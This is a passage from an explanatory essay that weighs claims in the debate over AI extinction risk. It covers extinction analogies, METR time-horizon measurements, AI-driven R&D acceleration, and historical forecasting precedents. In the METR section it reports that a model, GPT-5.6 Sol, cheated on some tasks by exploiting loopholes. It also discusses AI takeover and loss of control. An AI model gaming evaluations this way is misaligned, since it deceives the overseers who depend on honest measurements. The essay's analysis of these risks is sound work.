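Such declines are still serious. IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025) reported that more than half of bird species are in decline. But populations can recover. The same announcement described a rebound in green sea turtles thanks to conservation, and Nitnaware, in *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*, reports that the number of sei whales has roughly tripled since the 1970s under international protection. In these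 cases humans, the smarter species, protected others, though only after nearly wiping some of them out.

### The rhinoceros and the Neanderthals

Tegmark's most careful example is the West African black rhinoceros. In TIME, he wrote that humans drove it extinct "not because we were rhino-haters" but because we were smarter and had other plans for its habitat and horns. This is accurate, though readers may not realise that the animal was a subspecies. Poachers killed the last of them for their horns, and IUCN declared the subspecies extinct in 2011, but several thousand black rhinos of other subspecies survive elsewhere in Africa. In the interview with The World, the animal appears as the "North American black rhino", which never existed. This may be a slip of the tongue or a transcription error.

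Intelligence alone can't explain why the rhino disappeared. Humans lived alongside rhinos in Africa for hundreds of thousands of years without wiping them out. The animals disappeared after people acquired rifles and built an international trade in horn. Advocates could reply that rifles and trade are products of intelligence, and that a superintelligent AI might develop its own equivalents much faster.

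The Neanderthals are a weaker example. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into Europe, and the timing suggests a connection. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that our lineage "likely" drove some other human species to extinction, and cite a 2008 paper by William Banks and colleagues that attributes the Neanderthals' extinction to competition with modern humans. Other researchers emphasise unstable climates, disease, or the inbreeding and bad luck that threaten any small, scattered population. These explanations can all be partly right.

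Tegmark's explanation that Neanderthals fared badly because we were smarter is unsupported. No one has established that they were less intelligent. Their brains were about as large as ours, and they made complex tools and controlled fire. Modern humans may also have absorbed some Neanderthal groups through interbreeding instead of killing or starving them, since most people with ancestry from outside Africa carry about 1% to 2% Neanderthal DNA.

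A commenter on the forum post *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* makes the broader claim that "we" out-competed and extinguished every other large-brained, highly social ape that has evolved since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If "we" means *Homo sapiens*, this is false, because *Homo habilis*, for example, died out about a million years before our species appeared.

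### A mechanism without a probability

The general claim that more intelligent species wipe out less intelligent ones is *misleading as worded*. Humans have wiped out many species, but most of the species we dominate still exist. Less intelligent life can also cause extinctions. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give the example of the Late Devonian period, when the rapid spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction. Three-quarters of all species died out, including many presumably smarter than plants.

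This example weakens the claim that intelligence decides who survives, but it supports another part of the argument for alarm. The plants destroyed other species by changing the environment, without any hostile intent. Humans have caused many extinctions in a similar way. May lists the main causes as over-exploitation, habitat destruction and the introduction of foreign species, none of which requires a wish to exterminate anything. The brush-tailed bettong, another Australian marsupial, probably died out because it lost its habitat and settlers brought foxes and cats. Tegmark expects that a superintelligence would be most likely to kill us as a side effect of pursuing something else.

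Advocates can therefore reply that they need only a mechanism, because they are arguing only that AI *could* kill everyone. Human history does show that a powerful species can destroy others without meaning to. This is a good reply to anyone who says the idea is absurd, but it doesn't establish how likely AI is to kill everyone.

The result also depends on which animals we compare ourselves to. About 6% of mammal species have died out in the past 126,000 years, but most of the largest ones in the Americas and Australia have. Rats and chickens have multiplied under human dominance. Freitas Groff includes intelligent species among his possible benchmarks for AI because most arguments about superhuman AI are about intelligence in general. But he warns that biological causes of extinction may not resemble the ways AI could cause it, and that superhuman AI may be a different kind of thing from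 any intelligent species.

Several of Tegmark's examples aren't extinctions. He has compared humanity's possible future to the lives of tigers in a zoo and cows on a factory farm. Both animals have lost control of their lives, but neither species has died out. Such a loss of control would be an existential catastrophe for humans if it were permanent. The history of human dominance over animals therefore supports a warning about losing control better than a warning about extinction.

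*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from evolution, arguing that general intelligence is the only biological strategy that threatens the survival of the species that has it, and that this danger is a "rapid and predictable" consequence of the trait. It also suggests that the danger could develop even faster with AI. But its evidence comes from a single species that has not gone extinct, which isn't enough to show that the outcome is predictable.

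Richards and colleagues argue that the ways one species drives another to extinction don't apply to current AI. AI doesn't compete with us for resources, because people supply its electricity and chips. It can't hunt us, and its effect on the climate is under human control. They think a superintelligence would recognise its dependence on people and try to preserve us. They concede that this could change if machines took over everything from mining to chip-making, but they expect that shift to take a long time and give people chances to intervene.

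The argument is stronger for today's systems than for the future ones that advocates worry about. Dependence also offers limited protection. Humans depend on cattle and keep more than a billion of them alive, but in conditions we would not choose for ourselves.

Sceptics also commonly reply that humans evolved whereas AI is designed. Natural selection favoured ancestors who competed for food, territory and mates, and an AI need not have any of those drives. This is a real difference, but people drove the rhino to extinction because they wanted its horn, not because they had an instinct to dominate it. An AI could likewise have a goal that conflicts with our survival without any instinct for conquest. Developers also don't write a language model's aims into it directly. They train it and then test how it behaves, so the reply works only if they can reliably give it the aims they intend, which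 the two sides disagree about. However, people can decide what kind of AI to build and whether to build it at all, whereas rhinos had no influence over how humans evolved.

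## How fast are AI capabilities growing?

The comparison with how people treated the rhino matters only if somebody builds a more capable AI. People who warn of extinction therefore cite growth rates, and sceptics cite signs that progress has stalled. Most of the growth figures come from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, and particularly from one chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that researchers and businesspeople repost the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) cited METR for the claim that AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. That is *misleading as worded*, because the chart shows a doubling in the length of certain software tasks.

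### How METR measures a time horizon

METR rates a model by its time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. METR explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with a result a computer can check. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the effect of one very slow attempt, and uses estimates where it has no reliable timings. Each model attempts every task six times.

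Models usually succeed at tasks that take a person a minute and usually fail at tasks that take days. METR fits a curve to this pattern, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance.

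Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
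| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

For Opus 4.6, the two horizons imply that *k* is about 0.6. The curve then predicts that the model has about a one-in-three chance of completing a task that takes a person 40 hours. It also puts the model's 90% horizon at about 18 minutes, so a "12-hour" model can still fail at short tasks.

The error bars are wide because METR had few long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 in its suite take a person 16 hours or more, and METR labels any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Cheating also makes horizons hard to measure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks by exploiting loopholes, so its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three measurements robust.

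METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now has a time horizon of about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

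### Seven months or four

The seven-month figure comes from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), which covered models released since 2019. Months later, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) noted that the doubling time might have dropped to four months in 2024. METR's fit to models released since 2023 now gives a doubling time of about 129 days. As a statement about the current pace, "every seven months" is *accurate but out of date*.

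The difference is large over a few years. Suppose a model has an 8-hour horizon and we want to know when a successor will reach 167 hours, which is about a month of full-time work:

log₂(167 ÷ 8) ≈ 4.4 doublings

4.4 × 7 months ≈ 31 months

4.4 × 4 months ≈ 18 months

From a 40-hour week, only about two doublings remain, which would take about seven months at the latest rate. This calculation assumes that the trend continues and isn't evidence that it will.

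ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so that error would shift the projected date of a month-long horizon by only four or five months.

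The statistician Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means a straight line on METR's chart doesn't show that AI improved by equal steps. Recent models are well past that easier range, so it can't explain their progress.

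### Can a model with a one-week horizon do any one-week job?

Faisal's headline could easily give that impression, and Metavert describes the horizon as how long an AI system "can work independently". METR rejects both readings. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and an AI agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

METR's human testers were also new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a freelancer without background knowledge two hours. An employee who knows the project might need far less time. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. Even within METR's suite, a horizon is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on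 the rest.

The new tasks in the November update show the gap more directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's work and found that none met the standard it expects of employees.

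*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies' tasks were messier than METR's, and the extrapolated horizons were themselves estimates, converted from another benchmark score, so the comparison doesn't show that METR measured its tasks wrongly. But a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so a forecast of office work that uses METR's chart and ignores the gap could be more than a year too early.

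The claim that a model can do any job as long as its time horizon is *false*.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Forecasts of superintelligence within a few years often assume that AI will help build better AI, which will then help build the next generation even faster. The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

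Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

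METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports a much higher number from informal polls of employees, who said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Someone who can set up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for the results, so an employee can speed up far more than the company does.

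Readers can't check the central estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. The score also covers only well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out this limit when it summarised the finding by saying Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year earlier.

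Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself. The company found no significant speed-up in October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's newest model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. Because this was a self-assessment based on an internal index, outsiders have even less evidence for judging it than they have for METR's report.

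A month later, the head of the same lab seemed to contradict it. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu calling recursive self-improvement "a major factor" in the lab's recent gains. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Both statements could be true, since this help might not speed up overall progress if the remaining problems are also getting harder, but they would leave most readers with opposite impressions.

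AI progress can speed up without continuing to accelerate by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out what self-sustaining acceleration would take. In its model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. If a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the flow of new improvements by more than 1%, with the same people and chips, growth keeps speeding up for as long as that remains true. If it raises the flow by less than 1%, growth slows unless somebody adds more researchers or computing power.

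By one rough calculation, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive, compared with an actual gain of about 9% since coding agents appeared. The effect has been getting stronger.

Based on METR's evidence, the claim that AI is speeding up its own development is *accurate* for Anthropic, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The stronger claim that AI already improves itself without people is *false*. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) thought Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

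### Compute and cost

People still cite OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute*, which found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4–5x per Year* (2024) used more data and a longer period, and found growth equivalent to a doubling every five to six months. The older figure is *accurate but out of date*.

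Prices have fallen even faster than compute has grown. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In its most striking example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That is a 750-fold drop, while 13-fold a year would give about 47-fold over 18 months, so quoting the example as typical overstates the trend.

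Falling AI prices let more people use a given ability and let a company run more copies of a model for the same money, but they don't show that the best models can do anything new.

### Has progress hit a wall?

Claims that AI progress had stalled spread in November 2024, when The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved less than earlier generations. In the AAAI survey, many researchers expressed similar doubts about simply scaling up existing methods. Results since then contradict the claim that AI as a whole has stopped improving.

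ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which the player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1% (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to the foundation's results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The claim that AI can barely score on the test was therefore out of date after about eight months, but anyone who cites the 100% score should mention the adapted setup.

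*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on work closer to ordinary jobs. It gave them real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. About a year later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The claim that "AI fails at 97.5% of freelance jobs" is therefore *accurate but out of date*, though the best model still fell short on more than half of the projects.

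Forecasts can go out of date just as quickly. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for METR's longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March she thought this was much too cautious (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The working week that Faisal reported in November, around 40 hours, matches the 80th percentile of her January forecast.

High scores can also hide weaknesses. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that people find easy, building on questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question, the average fell to 86%. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. A system that scores 97% may still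 need supervision, because at that rate a chain of 20 independent steps would go wrong nearly half the time.

A more careful sceptic could say that nobody knows whether progress is slowing down, because nobody has a proper scale for it. A forum post, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better but not how much better. This is a serious objection to confident talk of "exponential" progress in general intelligence, and equally to claims of a slowdown. But a ranking is enough to show that newer models keep beating older ones, so the objection doesn't save the claim that progress has hit a wall.

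The claim that AI progress has hit a wall is false, though AI has improved much more on tasks with checkable answers than on tasks that need judgment.

### Do 95% of company AI projects fail?

This number comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025) by Challapally, Pease and colleagues at MIT's NANDA project. In the first half of 2025 they interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects.

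The 5% that succeeded were organisations that had put custom or task-specific AI tools into full use. Of all the organisations, 60% had looked into such tools and only 20% had run a pilot, so about a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. The report's summary describes the 5% as a share of pilots, which helps explain why journalists did too. About 40% of organisations reported deploying general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

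"Failure" also included projects that had not yet produced a measurable effect on profit. Other surveys from 2025 set a lower bar for success and found higher success rates. McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025* found that 39% of nearly 2,000 respondents attributed at least some of their company's earnings to AI. About three-quarters of the roughly 800 business leaders surveyed for the Wharton School's *Accountable Acceleration* reported positive returns. Managers may overrate their own projects, so these surveys do not clearly refute the failure figure, and none of the three studies covers the agents of late 2026.

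The 95% claim is *misleading as worded*. Even a correct version would be weak evidence about extinction risk, because a company can fail to make money from a powerful technology when its staff don't use it or its data are disorganized.

### Does AI slow programmers down by 19%?

The 19% comes from an experiment that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust polls like the one at Anthropic.

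These developers knew their code extremely well, so AI could help them less than it would help a newcomer. Most of them used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. METR published newer results in February 2026, the month covered by its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Developers from the original study now took about 18% *less* time with AI, and newly recruited ones took about 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers would no longer submit tasks they might have to do without AI.

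METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, gave participants eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight. The pilot had no group without AI, so it can't provide a new figure to replace the 19%, but it does show that results from one model can go out of date within months.

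"AI slows programmers down by 19%" is *misleading as worded* because it generalizes from a result about 16 experts using early-2025 tools.

### From capability to extinction

Rapid progress supports the first step of the argument for alarm, that companies will soon build AI more capable than people. It also weakens the sceptical premise that fixed limits prevent such systems from being built, although progress could still slow before then. The other steps need separate evidence, because METR's tasks measure whether a model can write and debug software. Even a very long time horizon on those tasks wouldn't show what goals the model would pursue or whether people could stop it.

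METR assesses AI capabilities separately from catastrophic risk. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

The growth rate matters mainly because it affects how much time is left for safety research. If making superintelligence safe takes ten years of research, it matters a great deal whether superintelligence arrives in three years or thirty. AI could also speed up safety research, which would offset some of the lost time. How much it helps depends partly on how companies divide their computing power between safety and improving capabilities. METR had planned to check that division at Anthropic, but the company dropped the check halfway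 through.

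## Do the historical precedents hold up?

Nobody can measure a future AI system, so people look at how earlier forecasts about technology turned out. Those who warn of extinction tend to cite experts who dismissed a technology shortly before it arrived, while sceptics tend to cite warnings of disasters that didn't happen.

### Moonshine and a London traffic light

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that hopes of atomic power were "moonshine". The next day, the story goes, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the idea behind the atomic bomb, while crossing a London street. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has used the story to argue that somebody may see how to do something only hours after an authority calls it impossible.

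Rutherford did say that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Backreaction's *Moonshine in Rutherford's brain* (2011) reproduces the report in The Times of 12 September, in which he also called splitting atoms with protons "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy". The post defends him, arguing that he was discussing the proton beam of a new accelerator, which would never have produced useful power.

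That defence may be too generous. A 1939 biography reports that he told the same meeting that nobody could control atomic energy to a commercially useful extent, and that "we are not likely ever to be able to do so". This covers every method, not just protons. Newspapers abroad also took him to mean atomic power in general. The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported the news in New Zealand under the heading "A theory exploded".

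Rutherford's private beliefs are harder to establish. The historian John Jenkin, quoted by Backreaction, thinks Rutherford knew that neutrons might release the energy and deliberately played down the prospect because he dreaded a new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also reports that he feared the release of atomic energy before the world had learned to live in peace. That fear doesn't prove that he misled people on purpose. But if Jenkin is right, Rutherford did foresee the possibility, even though he is the standard example of an expert who failed to see something coming.

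The "next day" has weaker support. *England 1933*, a typescript of Szilard's recollections, contains two accounts of his idea, and neither gives a date. In the longer one he puts the meeting in "August or September or October 1933" and remembers pondering the newspaper report as he walked around London. The exact date appears in Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). In *The man who dreamed of the atom bomb*, the historian Jardine prefers early October, partly because a heavy cold had kept Szilard away from the lecture, though she calls this surmise.

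Szilard thought some element might absorb one neutron and emit two. If each of those neutrons split another atom, the number of splittings would double at every step, and after 80 doublings it would roughly equal the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. He didn't know of any such element, but he suspected beryllium, partly because physicists were using a wrong figure for the mass of helium.

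On his blog, Nuclear Secrecy, the historian Alex Wellerstein examined Szilard's 1934 patent. Its main scheme had carbon and beryllium passing particles back and forth, including a double neutron that nobody had observed. A version in which beryllium released two ordinary neutrons would have used up energy instead of producing it. Wellerstein concludes that the patent described neither a bomb nor really a reactor, and that people could reasonably dismiss it until the discovery of nuclear fission in late 1938. A commenter on the post thinks he undervalues Szilard and points out that Rutherford had proposed double neutrons in 1920.

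The claim that Rutherford dismissed atomic power as moonshine in 1933 is *accurate*, but the claim that Szilard conceived the chain reaction the next day is *unsupported*. Even if Russell is right that only hours passed, that was the time between Rutherford's dismissal and Szilard's idea. The first reactor started up nine years later, in December 1942.

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an exchange between the physicists Isidor Rabi and Enrico Fermi. When Rabi asked about a chain reaction, Fermi answered "Nuts!", then explained that he meant a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". The website presents this as a great expert getting it wrong. "Nuts!" was a poor answer, but an estimate of 10% isn't wrong just because the event happened.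 Events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten.

### Fifty years, or a million

In a November 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, reproduced in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, Wilbur Wright said that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville "that men would not fly for 50 years". The brothers were flying two years after that remark. Wright said the shock had made him refrain from prediction ever since, although he predicted in the same speech that the future of aviation would be magnificent.

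Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes another account by Wilbur, in which he recalled saying that people would fly some day but that it "would not be within our lifetime". He was 34 in 1901, so this roughly agrees with the fifty-year version. Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years. All three accounts are recollections, but two are Wilbur's own, so the fifty-year claim is *accurate* as far as anyone can tell.

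Wilbur knew as much about flight as almost anyone alive, so he is a better example than Rutherford of an expert misjudging his own field. He was also discouraged, because that summer's glider had produced much less lift than the brothers had calculated. They suspected that the published figures they had used were wrong.

The New York Times editorial appeared on 9 October 1903, two days after Samuel Langley's flying machine fell into the Potomac River and 69 days before the Wrights flew. *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn’t Fly For A Million Years* (Funnell, 2025) gives the fuller text. The editorial's writer supposed that a bird might need a thousand years to evolve flight from rudimentary wings, or ten thousand from none. Mathematicians and mechanics might then manage it in "from one million to ten million years", a thousand times as long in each case.

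The popular version gets the numbers and the date right, so it too is *accurate*, but the editorial was a newspaper making fun of Langley. Anyone who presents it as the expert forecast of its day is misleading people. Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong*, which tells the story at the newspaper's expense, admits that Langley's machine really was a fiasco. (Funnell makes a slip of her own. She says that the Wrights' aircraft reached a height of 852 feet, which was the *distance* it covered on its longest flight.)

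### Three in a million

In 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb asked whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough heat to fuse more, until the whole atmosphere burned. According to a popular story, the Manhattan Project calculated that the chance was three in a million and accepted it. Max Tegmark and three students at MIT drew on this precedent in 2025, when they proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a very powerful AI. It is named after Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago.

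The three-in-a-million figure comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in The American Weekly in 1959, after interviewing Compton. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, she presented it as a limit, and the project was to go ahead only if the calculated chance was below it. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* adds that, in her account, the calculated chance was slightly below the limit. The science writer Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives the odds as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure.

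Compton had described a stricter rule in his memoir three years earlier, writing that the bombs must never be made without a "firm and reliable conclusion" that they could not explode the air or the sea.

The technical record contains no such probability. Hans Bethe, who led theoretical work at Los Alamos, estimated that the first bomb would not produce the temperature or pressure needed to ignite the air. According to Physics Today, nobody had yet measured how readily the relevant nuclei fuse. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the fuller argument in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first test. A fire in the air can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the hot gas loses it as radiation. They calculated that the gas would always lose energy faster than fusion released it.

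According to *A critical look*, they also allowed a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed, and they thought further work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

A ratio of energy lost to energy gained can't be converted into a probability without an estimate of the chance that the physics is wrong, which the report doesn't give. Compton never corrected Buck, so *A critical look* infers that he probably did mention the figure to her. That is a reasonable inference about what Compton said in 1959, but it isn't evidence of a calculation in 1945. The claim that the Manhattan Project accepted a three-in-a-million risk is *unsupported*.

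Bethe told Horgan that it had never occurred to him that the test would set the atmosphere on fire, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that the physicists found this "incredibly impossible". Sceptics could therefore cite this case too, because experts examined a doomsday claim and correctly rejected it. But such calculations can go wrong. In 1954 American weapons designers overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and a bomb they expected to yield about six megatons yielded fifteen.

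### "Too dangerous to release"

Sceptics often cite the precedent of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. They recall that the company called it too dangerous to release, then point out how weak it looks now. The Guardian reported in its headline that the model "may be too dangerous to release, say creators".

OpenAI's announcement was more tentative. The company said it was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", and listed fake news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It released a small version immediately and larger ones in May and August. In November it released the full model, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

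The claim is *misleading as worded*. OpenAI did hold GPT-2 back over concerns about harm, but the concern was fake text, and its announcement contained nothing about extinction. Critics can fairly say that OpenAI overestimated what people would do with GPT-2, but the worry wasn't silly, since machine-written spam and fake articles became common once better models were available.

### Hinton and the radiologists

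People who doubt Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about extinction often cite his best-known bad forecast. At a conference in Toronto in 2016 he said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years. He then added, "It might be 10 years," a period that has just ended.

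Hospitals ignored the advice. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025, and that radiologists earned an average of $520,000 a year. The Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute counted about 37,500 radiologists treating Medicare patients in 2023. It expects that number to grow by about 26% by 2055 even if the number of training places doesn't grow.

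Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The distinction is fair, because American regulators have cleared hundreds of AI tools for reading scans, and radiologists also plan examinations, talk to patients and advise other doctors. But he had advised people to stop training radiologists, and following that advice would have made today's shortage worse.

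Hinton did say in 2016 that we should stop training radiologists. This is some evidence against trusting his predictions about timing, particularly about when AI will replace people at work. It has much less bearing on whether a system far more capable than people would be safe.

### Has every prediction of doom failed?

The claim that past predictions of doom have all been wrong is true if doom means human extinction. But it would be true however dangerous the world was, because nobody would be alive to make the claim if such a prediction had come true. The claim is false if doom means a very large disaster. Epidemiologists warned for decades about a pandemic caused by a new respiratory virus, and the World Health Organization estimates that Covid-19 led to about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

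Some predictions of disaster were wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people will starve to death". The decade had terrible famines, but they killed far fewer people than that. Higher-yielding wheat and rice, which farmers were already planting when he wrote, helped prevent starvation on the scale he predicted.

The Y2K bug is a more difficult case. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so in 2000 they would read "00" as 1900. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 0 and get −65. Companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars finding and fixing such code, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. One of the more serious failures was in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages and more than 150 pregnant women received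 wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

A US Senate committee titled its final report "Crisis Averted". The economist John Quiggin disagreed, because countries that spent much less, and small businesses that did almost nothing, also had few problems. Defenders of the spending reply that those countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that others had already repaired.

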